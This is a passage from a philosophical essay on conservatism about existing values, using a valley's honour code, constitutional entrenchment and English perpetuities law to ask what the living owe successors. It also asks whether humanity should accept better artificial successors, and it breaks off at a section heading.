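The grandparents don't need conservatism to justify resisting the change, since they think it is for the worse. The grandchildren judge the change to be a gain larger than any modest value of Δ. Under strict impartial benevolence, Δ is zero because only people's welfare counts. The two sides therefore disagree about how much loyalty existing things deserve, as well as about which way of life is better.

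Conservatism makes a difference only if an independent standard ranks the new way slightly higher. The two sides might agree, for example, that long lives, friendship and freedom from fear are good, and find that people would have a little more of them under benevolence. If Δ is 10, the valley should stay as it is.

But the grandparents can use this argument only if they admit that something other than honour decides which way of life is better. They would then be keeping the code as the town keeps its statue, because it is fine and already there. A man who protects a guest to conserve the valley's heritage is not doing quite what his grandfather did, because his grandfather believed he owed guests protection. The historian Dean Blackburn makes a related point about politics in *In The Shadows*, arguing that once people become conscious of a tradition as a tradition, they can't justify it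 by its existence alone and must also give rational grounds for it.

It also matters what "better" means. If impartial benevolence is nearer the truth about what people owe each other, those who stay loyal to the honour code are loyal to a mistaken view. If instead both are decent ways to live, each responding to something that matters, and people would only be slightly happier under the new one, the grandparents can stay loyal to the old way without making a moral mistake. Conservatism about value systems is most plausible in this case. If there is no common scale on which to rank the two, people in the valley can keep their way of life without turning down anything better.

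### Does conservatism have values of its own?

If neither side's standard can settle the matter, conservatism might supply one that can. In a passage that O'Hara quotes, Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin distinguish three forms of conservatism. "Adjectival" conservatives share other people's values but have a different attitude towards them. "Substantive" conservatives hold a value that other people don't recognise. "Practical" conservatives differ only in their beliefs about how the world works. Their *Practical conservatism* explores whether the role of conventions in political life could justify favouring the status quo. In the valley, for example, travellers can set out over the pass knowing that every door will open. They would lose this assurance if each household followed its own theory of benevolence.

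O'Hara defends adjectival conservatism. In his view, every conservative holds some values, but no value is common to all conservatives. Edmund Burke was a Christian, yet he defended Hindus and Muslims when British officials in India disregarded their religions. O'Hara also imagines a substantive conservative who prizes hospitality and honour but lives in a benevolent society that lacks them. She would want to change the society to introduce them, while an adjectival conservative would still be nervous about the change.

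O'Hara describes Brennan and Hamlin as neutral between the adjectival and substantive views, but Blackburn cites their *Conservative Value* (2016), along with O'Hara's work, as defending the idea that conservatives can hold different values in different circumstances. Blackburn objects that caution about change is empty until someone says which institutions are worth protecting. After the French Revolution, Burke wanted to restore the old order, which made him the innovator. O'Hara's rule puts the burden of proof on the innovator, so Burke could meet it only by arguing that the old order was better. The rule would also protect a socialist state that had lasted for centuries as much as an ancient monarchy.

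O'Hara (2021) replies in *What Conservatives Value* that conservatives usually inherit their values from their culture. Blackburn insists in his *Response to ‘What Conservatives Value’* that these values still determine which policies conservatives support. Margaret Thatcher and Ian Gilmour, her opponent within the Conservative Party, could both defend their policies with conservative arguments. They disagreed because Gilmour valued the paternalism of Britain's post-war settlement and Thatcher didn't. O'Hara had used the same quarrel to show that adjectival conservatives can have competing values, so the two writers agree about the example and differ mainly over whether the caution or the values come first.

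Adjectival conservatism therefore can't settle the valley's dispute. The grandparents inherited honour, but if the grandchildren get their way, later generations will inherit benevolence. A substantive conservatism could choose between the two. Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, argues that people value the same institutions differently, so a bias towards the status quo can't give everyone a reason to be conservative. He thinks conservatives should instead aim at order, which preserves what a society has learned from experience. On this view, the honour code deserves to survive only if it serves order well, and the valley may be more orderly without its feuds.

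### When the old values were mistaken

Cohen said there is nothing to conserve in injustice. Blackburn quotes his remark that "wanting to conserve what has value is consistent with wanting to destroy disvalue". Blackburn complains that this makes conservatism secondary, since we have to decide what is valuable before we know what to conserve. He adds that Cohen himself allowed that injustice might have some kind of value, which equality would have to "trump".

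We can decide whether a statue is valuable and then ask whether to keep it. This is harder with a value system because people use it to decide what is valuable. Under the valley's code, a host who avenges a guest has acted justly. If we exclude revenge because it is unjust, we are judging the code by another standard.

A conservative can reply that a practice may be valuable even if the standard behind it is partly wrong. The valley's people might be mistaken about revenge and still have developed a tradition of great generosity, with songs and manners worth keeping. They could keep welcoming travellers and give up the killings. This is sensible as long as they can separate the two. If travellers are safe only because everybody fears a host's revenge, the valley may have to lose some of its hospitality to end the feuds. Cohen's principle would still give people a reason to regret that loss,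 but not a reason to continue the feuds.

### When one system has become another

Suppose the valley's feasts shrink each decade, families begin to send money abroad instead, and after a century nobody keeps a guest room. No single year stands out as the end of the old system. If we can't say when people have replaced a value system, it may seem pointless to tell them to preserve it.

Patten (2011), in *Rethinking Culture*, tries to distinguish a culture that changes from one that disappears. Will Kymlicka had noted that Quebec's culture survived the Quiet Revolution of the 1950s and 1960s, though its character changed dramatically. Patten denies that a culture survives as long as its own members choose the changes, as this example might suggest. He cites Misael, a member of the Machiguenga people in the Peruvian Amazon, whose skill with a bow was legendary. Misael left his village for a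 river port because the school there was better, though the work open to him was menial. He chose this himself, yet his children were losing the culture he grew up in.

Patten proposes that a culture continues as long as its existing members control how the next generation is raised, through families, schools, work and the media. Quebec's francophones kept this control, but Misael gave it up when he moved. By this test, the valley's culture survives if the grandchildren learn benevolence from their grandparents, but is lost if the state sends them to distant boarding schools to learn the same benevolence.

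This is a good account of what many minorities are trying to protect, but it is too permissive for a conservative about values, because the valley's culture could continue while its people reversed every value they held. Patten also notes that one culture can have two continuations, as the French culture of 1600 did by 1800, one in France and one in French Canada. If half the valley emigrated and kept the feasts while the other half stayed and took up benevolence, both halves could claim to continue the old culture.

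What counts as the existing system also depends on which features we look at. Nebel gives the example of New Coke, the sweeter drink that replaced Coca-Cola's classic formula in 1985. A customer who wants the status quo might care more about the brand than the taste. Similarly, the grandchildren might call their donations to refugees "hospitality" and feel that nothing important has changed, while their grandparents notice only that the guest room is empty.

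Conservatives can reply that vague boundaries don't make preservation meaningless. There is no exact point at which All Souls would cease to be All Souls, but it plainly would if it became a record label. People can also preserve a tradition without freezing it. Scheffler (2009), in *Immigration and the significance of culture*, holds that attempts to prevent cultural change are misdirected, and that legitimate preservation is the creative extension of inherited practices. Jeffers (2015), in *The Ethics and Politics of Cultural Preservation*, defends the preservation of cultural groups against Scheffler's and Jeremy Waldron's doubts, and argues that it can be obligatory as part of resistance to colonialism and racism. That argument for obligation depends on what outsiders have done to a group, so it would apply to a valley under foreign rule but not to one whose own children have changed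 their minds.

### When the old values lead to new ones

The valley's people might arrive at benevolence by taking hospitality seriously. A host who feeds an enemy already believes that a person's need can matter more than their tribe. Her granddaughter asks why this should be true only of people who reach the door, since someone too weak to cross the pass needs food even more. If the host can't find a good answer, her own values give her a reason to change them. Keeping the code unchanged would mean ignoring part of what she had learned from it.

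O’Hara accepts that a tradition can contain this kind of argument, and quotes Alasdair MacIntyre's remark that vital traditions "embody continuities of conflict". In a passage Blackburn quotes, O’Hara even imagines a society that changes all its laws every third Tuesday. A conservative could defend this habit if the society had lasted a long time and its people were happy and suffered no obvious injustice. Blackburn answers that we need values to decide whether such a society is working well, and that a conservative living among enthusiastic innovators would have to give up any general caution about change.

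A conservative could therefore try to preserve the way the valley's people revise their values, rather than any particular set of values. They might keep the custom of arguing at the table after a feast, with the guest allowed to speak first. This gives a reason to object if an invader or a clever advertiser changes the people's minds for them, but it doesn't protect hospitality or honour from the arguments at the table. If the granddaughter argues against hospitality and persuades the table in terms that her grandmother accepts, the valley has kept its tradition of argument but may give up the feasts that went with it.

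## May the living impose their values on their successors, or must they?

A grandmother who loses the argument at the table may wish she had prevented it. While most of the valley still agreed with her, she and her friends could have written hospitality into its charter and forbidden anyone to repeal it. Value conservatism gives her a reason to want the feasts to continue, but having a reason to preserve something doesn't give her the right to control the people who will decide whether to keep it. Similarly, you may have an excellent reason to want your neighbour's old garden to survive without having the right to stop your neighbour from changing it.

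The living can try to preserve the feasts in milder or harsher ways.

| What the living do | In the valley | What successors must do to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the thing intact | Keep the guest rooms in repair and write down the songs | Stop using them |
| Teach its worth | Bring up children to serve at the feasts | Change their minds |
| Make reversal costly | Let three-quarters of households change the code, but no fewer | Win that majority |
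| Make reversal impossible | Forbid any change for ever | Break the law or overthrow it |

Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, similarly distinguishes making sure that later people inherit certain goods or institutions from constraining what they do with them. A further step is to claim that they should feel bound by our procedures and interpretations "as a matter of legitimacy". The grandchildren might have full legal power to repeal the code and still believe that using it would make them usurpers.

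### The case for permission

People can act only from the values they have. A grandmother can't consult the values her grandchildren will hold at forty, and she can't avoid influencing them by keeping quiet, since a child who never sees a guest at the table learns something from that too. If all upbringing shapes children, shaping them can't be wrong in itself.

This defends having an influence, but not every kind of influence. Parents have to speak some language to their children, but they don't have to stop the children from learning others.

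Partiality also supports the grandmother up to a point. If you may save your own mother from a fire before a stranger, the grandmother may spend her savings on the valley's feasts rather than on some other fine custom. But partiality covers only what is yours to give, such as your time, money and effort. It doesn't entitle you to cast a stranger's vote. If the valley's residents forbid all future change, they take away authority that their successors would otherwise have had.

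### The case for obligation

Some valuable things may have a claim on us even if we don't value them, and Nebel thinks opera is one of them. If so, our successors' indifference wouldn't cancel the claim, and the living might be able to protect a statue for centuries with little effort by passing a law.

The idea of trusteeship, familiar from Burke, is also relevant because the next generation won't be the last. If the grandchildren melt the statue, their own grandchildren will never see it. Perhaps the living should bind their grandchildren for the sake of those later descendants.

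But according to Nebel, Scheffler believes that we have no general obligation to care about every valuable thing. There are far more good paintings, languages and games than anyone could care about. If the grandmother does nothing wrong by ignoring opera, it is hard to see why she would have a duty to make her grandchildren care about feasts.

Scheffler's claim doesn't permit anyone to burn down the opera house, because we can owe restraint to things we don't care about. So we could have a duty to protect valuable things even if we had no duty to pass on our values. This reasoning works well for a statue, which people can preserve mostly by leaving it alone. But a duty to keep the feasts going would require labour from our successors as well as restraint.

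The argument from trusteeship has a different weakness. The grandchildren will be trustees in their turn, and to pass an unrepealable law is to assume that they will do the job worse than the living. That may be true if they are tempted to sell the statue for a quick profit. But the law also binds the later generations it was supposed to protect, even if they have excellent reasons to change it.

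### Objections a conservative should accept

Large enough gains can outweigh Cohen's reason to preserve things, but an unrepealable law blocks change however large the gain. If Δ is 10 for the valley's code, a gain of 50 would justify replacing it and a gain of 5 wouldn't. A permanent ban blocks both, as if Δ were infinite.

Defenders of the ban can reply that successors will misjudge the gains. If people overrate every novelty by 20 points, they will see a true gain of 5 as 25 and wrongly make the change. Raising the threshold from 10 to 30 would correct this error, so it supports a higher threshold rather than a ban. Even a three-quarters majority is a crude threshold, because votes measure how many people want a change rather than how much good it would do. A trivial improvement that everybody likes would pass, while one that freed a few families from blood feuds might fail.

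Another objection extends Cohen's complaint about maximisers to people who impose their values. Cohen denied that people are mere "vessels of value", a phrase Nebel quotes. A grandmother who sees her grandchildren chiefly as a way to keep hospitality alive seems to treat them as mere vessels.

She can answer that no tradition survives without people to carry it on, and that hoping her granddaughter will sing doesn't mean valuing her only as a singer. The test is whether the girl can refuse without being loved any less. If she can, her grandmother may argue and feel disappointed and still respect her judgement. Some teaching fails this test too. A school that punishes questions and hides alternatives may control people more thoroughly than a three-quarters rule does.

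Successors will also have conservative reasons of their own. A new way of life gains a claim to preservation once it exists, which is why Bader found that the verdict on a replacement can change after it happens. An entrenched law makes a difference only when a majority wants to depart from it, and by then many people may have grown attached to something else. The living could reply that entrenching the code early enough will prevent any rival from arising, so they will wrong nothing that exists. But this relies on the law to shape what people value, which teaching is likely to do better. The valley would hardly need the law unless the teaching failed, and then the law would bring the attachments of the dead into conflict with those of their successors.

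Finally, the successors' values may already count as existing, since Cohen's view also covers future things that are certain to arise. On that view, if benevolence is certain to prevail in the valley within a century, the grandparents should give it as much weight as hospitality.

They can reply that if they are able to prevent the change, it isn't certain in the relevant sense, and that if they can't prevent it, there is no point in trying. But they might be able to delay it by twenty years, and Bader finds it unclear what Cohen would want in that case. Cherishing the old thing might commit us to delaying its destruction, or the delay might show too little respect for the thing to come. Usually, though, we know only that our successors will have values of their own, not which ones. That is too little to give any particular future value a claim on us, although somebody will be there to judge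 what we leave.

### Who has authority over a constitution?

Political theorists have discussed this problem mostly in connection with constitutions. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, calls a generation sovereign if it has a realistic chance of living under constitutional provisions that it has chosen. Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, distinguishes effective sovereignty from jurisdictional sovereignty, which a generation has to the extent that other generations can't enforce their rules on it. A generation that is legally free may still lack effective sovereignty if it inherits only debts.

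Victor Muñiz-Fraticelli defends lasting constitutions in *The Problem of a Perpetual Constitution* (2009). In a passage that Tremmel quotes, he says that future generations are overwhelmingly "the beneficiaries, not the victims" of a constitution their predecessors enacted. He also argues that a people can't be sovereign until some norm gives it authority to act as one body, because without such a norm there are only individuals exercising arbitrary power. If so, a generation that rejects its whole constitution in the name of the people may be relying on that constitution for its authority to act as the people.

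Tremmel objects that this treats a people as a single unchanging body, when its members come and go. Even if a people needs a norm in order to act together, it may not need to keep the same one for ever. Tremmel also thinks that the claim about beneficiaries relies too heavily on a few Western examples. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 735 past and present constitutions and found that 28 per cent contained provisions that nobody could lawfully amend. These provisions most often protect the system of government. More than a hundred constitutions entrench a republic, some entrench a monarchy, and Iran's entrenches the Islamic character of the state.

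When citizens want to repeal a clause that harms them, respect for their sovereignty and concern for their welfare both favour letting them. The harder case is when they want to repeal a clause that is good for them. Defenders of rigid constitutions often mention Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. Tremmel accepts that a generation may bind itself in this way, but points out that Ulysses himself chose to be tied. Temporary bans are closer to Ulysses's case. Kuwait's constitution, for example, ruled out amendments for its first five years, so the ban applied mainly to people who were alive when it began.

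Some writers defend rigid constitutions by saying that later generations are always free to start a revolution. Tremmel considers this the most cynical argument for rigidity, because revolutions kill so many people. In *Constitutions and Future Generations*, Gosseries (2008) asks why a generation can't ignore the dead, just as other countries would ignore a country that claimed authority over foreigners living abroad. One answer is that living judges and police officers enforce the laws of the dead. For example, millions of young Iranians protested from 2009 onwards against a system that the constitution of 1979 protects, and the state suppressed them brutally.

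#### The living word

Recent debate has centred on Alessandro Ferrara's *Sovereignty across generations* (2023). Ferrara regards the living as one segment of a people that includes its past and future members, and calls this view sequential. On the rival, serial view, a constitution is like a car that passes from owner to owner, and each owner may use it however they like, regardless of how earlier owners used it.

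Ferrara's limit on change is a form of reciprocity between generations. As Azmanova (2024) explains it, the living must not alter the essentials of the constitution in a way that would make it less reasonable for past or future generations to accept life under it. This gives each generation some protection from those before and after it. But if the grandparents and grandchildren in the valley disagree about what is reasonable, reciprocity doesn't determine whose standard they should use.

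Gosseries defends the serial view with two ideas. The first is that the last word prevails. If a patient changes her instructions about medical treatment while her mind is clear, doctors should follow the new ones, and her earlier self has no authority over her. Gosseries thinks a court may likewise depart from its own decision of a year ago, provided it explains why. The second idea, the living word, is that people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects them. If present decisions can't significantly affect the dead, the dead should have no say in them, though their arguments may still persuade us on their merits alone.

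When the living pass a law that cannot be repealed, most of its effects may fall on people who had no vote on it, and it will go on governing them after its makers have died. Anyone who denies that the dead have authority over the living should therefore hesitate to claim authority over future generations.

Ferrara objects that the serial view gives no grounds for criticizing a country in which six generations in a row each overturn the system of government. Gosseries agrees that something has gone wrong but denies that any of the six acted illegitimately, and instead blames the cost of the changes, the uncertainty they cause and perhaps the loss of the country's identity. Gosseries also imagines the reverse, in which generation after generation keeps an inefficient and possibly unfair system that an unwise first generation set up. Neither case refutes either view, because both views are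 about who may decide, not what they should choose.

This result helps value conservatives. The loss of a country's identity is the kind of loss that concerned Cohen at All Souls, and avoiding it can be a strong reason for the living to keep an old constitution, even if its founders have no authority over them.

#### Protecting successors by binding them

The living sometimes entrench rules to protect later people from harm. Tremmel cites a survey by Dirth that found references to the environment or sustainable development in the constitutions of 120 countries, 37 of which explicitly mention future generations. Poland's constitution limits public debt to three-fifths of national income. Gosseries's 2008 article calls constitutions a double-edged sword because every added guarantee for future people also restricts what they can decide. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* similarly argues that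 addressing either problem, harm to future people or limits on their choices, makes the other worse.

The conflict is milder for some rules than for others. A limit on debt may hamper successors in an emergency, but it leaves them with money to spend on whatever they value, whereas a rule that they must spend the money on feasts makes the choice for them. In *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity*, Gosseries (2014) accepts that concern for later generations can justify some rigidity. Gosseries also argues that successors may have good reasons, such as stability and peaceful transitions, to follow inherited amendment rules without owing obedience to the people who wrote them. Tremmel proposes that a commission review the constitution about every 25 years, so that each generation has a say but the basic rules aren't always in dispute.

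### A German clause, an English trust and a listed building

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law*, can be amended if two-thirds of each legislative chamber agree (Article 79(2)). But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment affecting the division of the country into states, the states' participation in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy.

In its *Judgment of 30 June 2009*, Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, called this "eternity clause" a response to historical experience of "a creeping erosion or sudden breakdown" of a free democratic order. No parliament can lawfully amend these principles, however large its majority. But the court declined to decide whether the clause would also bind the German people if they freely adopted a new constitution. According to GHDI, a collection of German historical documents,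 the founders regarded the Basic Law as provisional and hoped that a constitution for the whole of Germany would succeed it. Instead, the Basic Law itself became that constitution on reunification in 1990.

Value conservatism is a poor explanation of most of Article 79(3). Germans would have had as much reason to protect human dignity in 1949 if the idea had been new to them, so they don't protect it just because it is an existing value. By protecting democracy, the clause also protects the power of later majorities to decide nearly everything else. Federalism is different, because a country can be free and democratic without being a federation. If Germans ever came to prefer a single central government, this part of the clause would block a reasonable choice, and its defenders would have to show that federalism is worth keeping for more than its familiarity.

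English law puts tighter limits on permanent control over private property. The Ministry of Justice explains in its notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* that judges developed the rule against perpetuities in the late seventeenth century to curtail one generation's control over how later ones use property. Under the old rule, a future interest had to take effect, if at all, within 21 years of the death of somebody alive when the gift was made. A man could leave his house to the first of Anne's children to reach 21, because any child who reached that age would do so within 21 years of her death. But he couldn't leave it to the first of them to become a doctor, since that might happen much later. For most new trusts in England and Wales, the 2009 Act replaced this period with a fixed limit of 125 years.

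A related rule arose from the will of a rich man named Thellusson, who ordered his trustees to save up the income from his estate so that none of the descendants living when he died could benefit from it. The will caused a public outcry and fears that such fortunes might grow large enough to threaten the Crown. The 2009 Act largely abolished the resulting limits on saving up income, except for charities.

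Charities have more freedom in other respects. Suppose a collector gives a painting in trust to a museum for as long as the museum displays it, after which it returns to the collector's family. The 125-year limit applies to the family's right to reclaim the painting. But if the collector gives it to one charity on condition that the public can see it, and names a second charity to receive it if the first breaks the condition, the limit doesn't apply. The collector's wish could then bind museums for centuries. The law gives the dead more power over things they leave for the public than over things they leave to their families. That distinction seems sensible, but having to display the painting could become a burden if people stopped wanting to see it. Bermuda's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*, by contrast, confines the rule to land in Bermuda.

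Heritage law usually makes a decision to preserve something hard to reverse, but not impossible. In England, anyone who wants to demolish a listed building needs consent from the planning authorities, who can grant it for a good enough reason. This is close to a legal version of Cohen's limited bias, and it applies even to owners who see nothing special in their buildings. It also leaves most of the judgement to the living, since current officials decide each application and Parliament could repeal the whole system by an ordinary vote.

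Demolition also binds successors, which is a reply to those who find even this too restrictive. A later generation can still knock down a building that an earlier one protected, but it cannot bring back the original once it has been demolished.

### What the living may do and what they owe

This asymmetry supports a limited duty. The living shouldn't destroy irreplaceable things of great value, or let them perish, when keeping them would be only a small burden. They should also pass on some understanding of why people valued these things, because successors who inherit a statue without its history may not understand what they are deciding whether to keep. And they should leave institutions through which their successors can make that decision. They don't have to ensure that their successors agree with them, and the duty weakens as the burden of keeping things grows.

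The living may do more than they are obliged to do. They may teach their values with conviction, spend their own resources on the things they love, and slow down hasty changes by requiring large majorities or a period of delay. They should accept the same restrictions themselves, and successors must have a realistic chance of overcoming them within their own lifetimes. A permanent ban on change could be justified only to protect something like basic rights or democracy, which successors need in order to judge freely at all. The ban would then be justified by what successors are owed, not by the living's attachment to what exists.

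The grandmother may therefore fill her house with guests, teach every child the songs and ask the people of the valley to wait ten years before changing the code. She must tell her grandchildren honestly about the feuds as well as the feasts. If they still prefer to send the money abroad after hearing all this, she may grieve, but she has no right to stop them.

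## Should humanity accept successors whose values are better but different?

The grandchildren in the valley had at least heard the old songs before they gave them up. Humanity's successors might instead be beings we design or beings from elsewhere, and their values might be better than ours even by a standard we accept. The philosopher Bernard Williams ends *The Human Prejudice* with such a case.

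Williams imagines intelligent aliens arriving on Earth. He thinks the ethical question would be easy if they came to destroy us, because we would defend ourselves. So he supposes that they are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much loyalty to one's own species or culture makes a society unstable, so they offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Finally, he supposes that they study our history and conclude that we can't be reformed and that this part of the universe will never improve while we are in it.

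Williams expects people to divide into resisters and collaborators. The collaborators believe correct moral principles are the same for all rational beings, so they are willing to accept the aliens' reasoning. Williams points out that such principles might only tell the two species to keep apart. But people who want to judge humanity by a wholly impartial standard can't be sure it won't condemn humanity. If they then hesitate, they can't be sure their reluctance isn't another self-serving prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at this point is "Which side are you on?"

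The question doesn't prove the resisters right. Williams's argument for them is that there is no "higher court" in which humanity could lose its case. People once believed that human beings mattered to God or to the universe. Williams thinks that critics of our preference for humans keep part of this belief when they say that it is simply *better* for the world to contain more intelligence or less suffering. He argues that nothing matters to the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thinks human beings can still matter more *to us*, and that we needn't claim more than that.

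Some utilitarians judge actions by imagining an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering equally. Williams answers that if we felt all the suffering in the world, even for a moment, we would want to annihilate the planet. He concludes that our limited sympathy keeps us sane and isn't a defect to correct. A utilitarian could reply that the observer would also feel all the world's joy, and that we can count suffering without feeling it.

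### Would the same argument excuse racism?

Racists also prefer people they think of as "us". Williams replies that racists have seldom treated race alone as a sufficient reason for discrimination. When they had to justify it, they made further false claims, for example that black people were less intelligent. By contrast, we usually help human beings just because they are human. Williams admits that our preference could still be a prejudice despite this difference. A racist who dropped the false claims and said only "they aren't my people" would be no better.

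Williams also observes that other animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought the only question about black people was how to treat them would already be prejudiced, because they can speak for themselves. This difference distinguishes our treatment of animals from racism. But it doesn't help the resisters, because the aliens can argue too, as Williams recognises, and so could artificial successors. Loyalty to our species therefore looks most like loyalty to a race in the cases where we would need to rely on it.

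Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams against Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu. Savulescu objects, among other things, that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and ignores how arbitrary it is to care about species.

Williams compares the resisters to Basques defending their culture. He notes that people tend to distrust group loyalty in the powerful but approve of it, up to a point, in the weak. Against wiser and stronger aliens, humanity would be the weaker group, which makes the resisters look more like a small nation than like white supremacists. The comparison favors humanity less if people are deciding whether to create successors, because then humans hold all the power.

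The last version of the story also involves killing, and people may resist being killed whether or not their species deserves special loyalty. To find out what loyalty adds, we need a case in which nobody dies early.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, provides one. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
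2. It will be comparatively easy to make these minds without human flaws such as cruelty, ageing and desires that nothing could satisfy.
3. If we can make future generations much better off without giving up much ourselves, we should do it, even when our choice changes who will exist.
4. The land, energy and materials that people use could support much better lives if artificial beings used them instead.
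5. So once people can create such beings, they should bring about the extinction of humanity and leave the resources to its successors.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial children instead of natural ones, or each human generation would be much smaller than the last, but nobody would ban natural children. Shiller argues that replacement would be "the good and decent thing" for our species to do, but doesn't insist that it is a duty.

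Shiller assumes the first premise but gives a reason for it. If neurons control everything we do, and engineers can reproduce what neurons do, then engineers should be able to build minds that behave like ours. Those minds might not feel anything, though, in which case replacing us with them would leave a world that nobody enjoyed. Shiller thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether they feel, but warns that people who rely on this doubt will have no answer if science removes it.

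Shiller supports the third premise with a weaker principle, that we shouldn't accept a small gain for ourselves if future generations would lose far more. For example, it would be wrong to go on warming the planet for our own economic gain. Yet our choice of policy will affect who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who suffer from a warmer climate may exist only because of the policy that caused it. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made them worse off. Our mistake must then be choosing worse lives over better ones, and Shiller infers that we also have reason to choose excellent lives over ordinary ones. Besides, most major policies will do some harm in the far future, so if benefits didn't count, we could hardly adopt any.

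This shows that benefits count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. The premise also applies only if we would lose comparatively little, so whether it applies depends on how much people would lose by being the last of their kind.

Shiller considers the objection that our imperfections give our lives depth. Shiller answers that designers could include whatever imperfections improve a life, and that it would be remarkable luck if we already had the right ones. This reply resembles Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test, in which people who favor the present amount of something must explain why that amount is best. Another objection is that we should improve human beings instead. Shiller replies that starting from scratch is probably easier, and that even perfect humans would need a great deal of food and space.

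The remaining objection is that humanity adds to the world's diversity. We don't replace blue whales with people just because people have better lives. Shiller responds that artificial beings could vary far more than humans do, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities.

### Partiality, interests and doubt

People can refuse Shiller's proposal out of partiality to their own kind. Parents wouldn't agree to lose a daughter so that a kinder and cleverer child could take her place, and many opponents of replacement feel the same way about humankind. They may add that this preference is inborn, but that isn't enough to justify it, since people also seem to have an inborn urge to hurt their rivals, which most of us try to restrain. Partiality could still be acceptable, because we restrain that urge to avoid harming people, and we can usually love our own children without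 harming anyone. Pugh and colleagues thought that partiality to humanity could at least break ties between persons. But Shiller's successors are supposed to have much better lives than ours, so the choice between them and us may not be a tie.

Another reason to refuse is the interests of people who already exist. Many of them want grandchildren, and many are working on projects they hope others will continue. Shiller thinks the last humans needn't despair, since they would have their artificial progeny for company. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that making such beings could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our deaths. This is consistent with his wish to use enhancement to protect our present way of life, because people can create artificial offspring without giving up natural ones. Artificial successors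 might satisfy a philosopher who hopes for future readers, but they would do little for someone who wants human grandchildren. If a generation were happy to be the last, though, its interests would no longer count against replacement.

People may also doubt that the successors would be better. Designers can be wrong about what makes a life good, and the successors' high opinion of themselves wouldn't settle whose standard to use. David Manheim and Ram Rachum raise a more general doubt in their 2025 series *A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment* ("alignment" means getting AI systems to act as people want). They argue that values conflict and that these conflicts help give life meaning, so an AI that made everything agreeable to everyone would destroy something important. They compare humanity to a parent whose child will never be a copy of the parent, and they would like AI to help communities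 keep their norms and manage their disputes. If they are right, we might judge a society of contented, harmonious successors to be better only because we overlooked what conflict contributes.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) thinks we should assume that we have "almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like". He therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully with many options still open. Human extinction would close many options, so the aim of keeping them open is a strong reason not to rush to replace humanity. It is a weaker reason to refuse for ever, because the successors might live among us for centuries and prove to be as good as their designers promised.

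In *On green*, Carlsmith uses another story about an alien to suggest that doubt can go too far. The essay is part of a 2024 series on how people should relate to beings they don't control, especially advanced AI. Carlsmith imagines an emissary from a civilisation billions of years old, whose understanding is far beyond ours. We should fear what it might do and judge it by our own standards, since great intelligence doesn't guarantee good values. But Carlsmith thinks we should also be ready to learn from it and to hear how it judges us, as sensible children do among adults who may or may not be trustworthy. We would neither collaborate with it nor resist it, at least until we knew more.

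### What Cohen's reason adds

Unlike Williams and Shiller, Carlsmith mentions Cohen, in an appendix on what the essay calls "green", an attitude of respect for what already exists and wariness of remaking it. Total utilitarians count possible people equally with actual ones. Carlsmith points out that, other things being equal, they would rather create a happy person who will live for 50 years than give an existing happy person another 40. The same reasoning can lead them to kill people to replace them with happier ones.

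Cohen's conservatism is one of Carlsmith's examples of giving actual things more weight. Another is people's grief when Sudan, the last male northern white rhino, died on 19 March 2018, leaving only two females, neither able to bear young. People mourned this particular kind of animal and not the possible species that never existed. But Carlsmith notes that conservation doesn't always involve turning down something better.

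Carlsmith is fairly unsympathetic to Cohen's principle and doesn't use it to argue against replacing humanity. Carlsmith thinks we should often just take the better thing once we have allowed for uncertainty, the downsides of the change, and people's preference for what they have. Conservatism may deserve some weight, but the important question is how much, and Cohen declined to say.

To see whether conservatism about existing value has any weight here, we have to set aside partiality, existing people's interests and doubt about which successors would be better. Suppose the people now alive would be equally content with human or artificial successors. Everyone knows the artificial ones would be slightly better, scoring 105 to humanity's 100 by a standard that all accept. An arbiter from another planet, who has no loyalty to either side, makes the choice.

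Shiller's reasoning favours the artificial successors. Cohen's gives the arbiter some reason to let humanity continue, provided that humanity is itself a valuable existing thing, as Frick believes, and not just a name for whoever is alive. Humanity would then be like a fine statue, which there is some reason to keep even if nobody would miss it. Shiller can think of little irreplaceable value in humans except that they are natural, which seems an arbitrary thing to prize. But Cohen's reason requires only that a thing is valuable and already exists, not that its value is irreplaceable.

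Suppose we could let blue whales die out painlessly and replace them with a new sea creature that is just as unusual and slightly happier. No whale worries about the future of its species, and the sea would be as diverse as before. If the replacement still seems regrettable, partiality to our own species can't explain why. Fondness for whales or status quo bias could explain it, so the case supports Cohen's view but doesn't prove it.

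Cohen's reason for keeping what is valuable, if it is real, applies to everyone, including the aliens in Williams's story. Loyalty gives human beings a reason to resist the aliens, but it gives the aliens no reason to spare us. On Cohen's view they have one, because there is much of value in us, however badly we have behaved, and aliens who would cheerfully clear us away for something better would be treating us as mere vessels for value. A follower of Cohen can therefore object to the aliens' plan without appealing to loyalty. On this view, successors who felt no reluctance at all about replacing us would also have worse values than ours in at least one respect.

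The same impartiality would give artificial beings with valuable lives the same kind of claim to preservation that humans have, once those beings existed. So although Cohen's principle can count against creating successors to take our place, it can't justify getting rid of them afterwards to restore a purely human world.

### When the gain is vast

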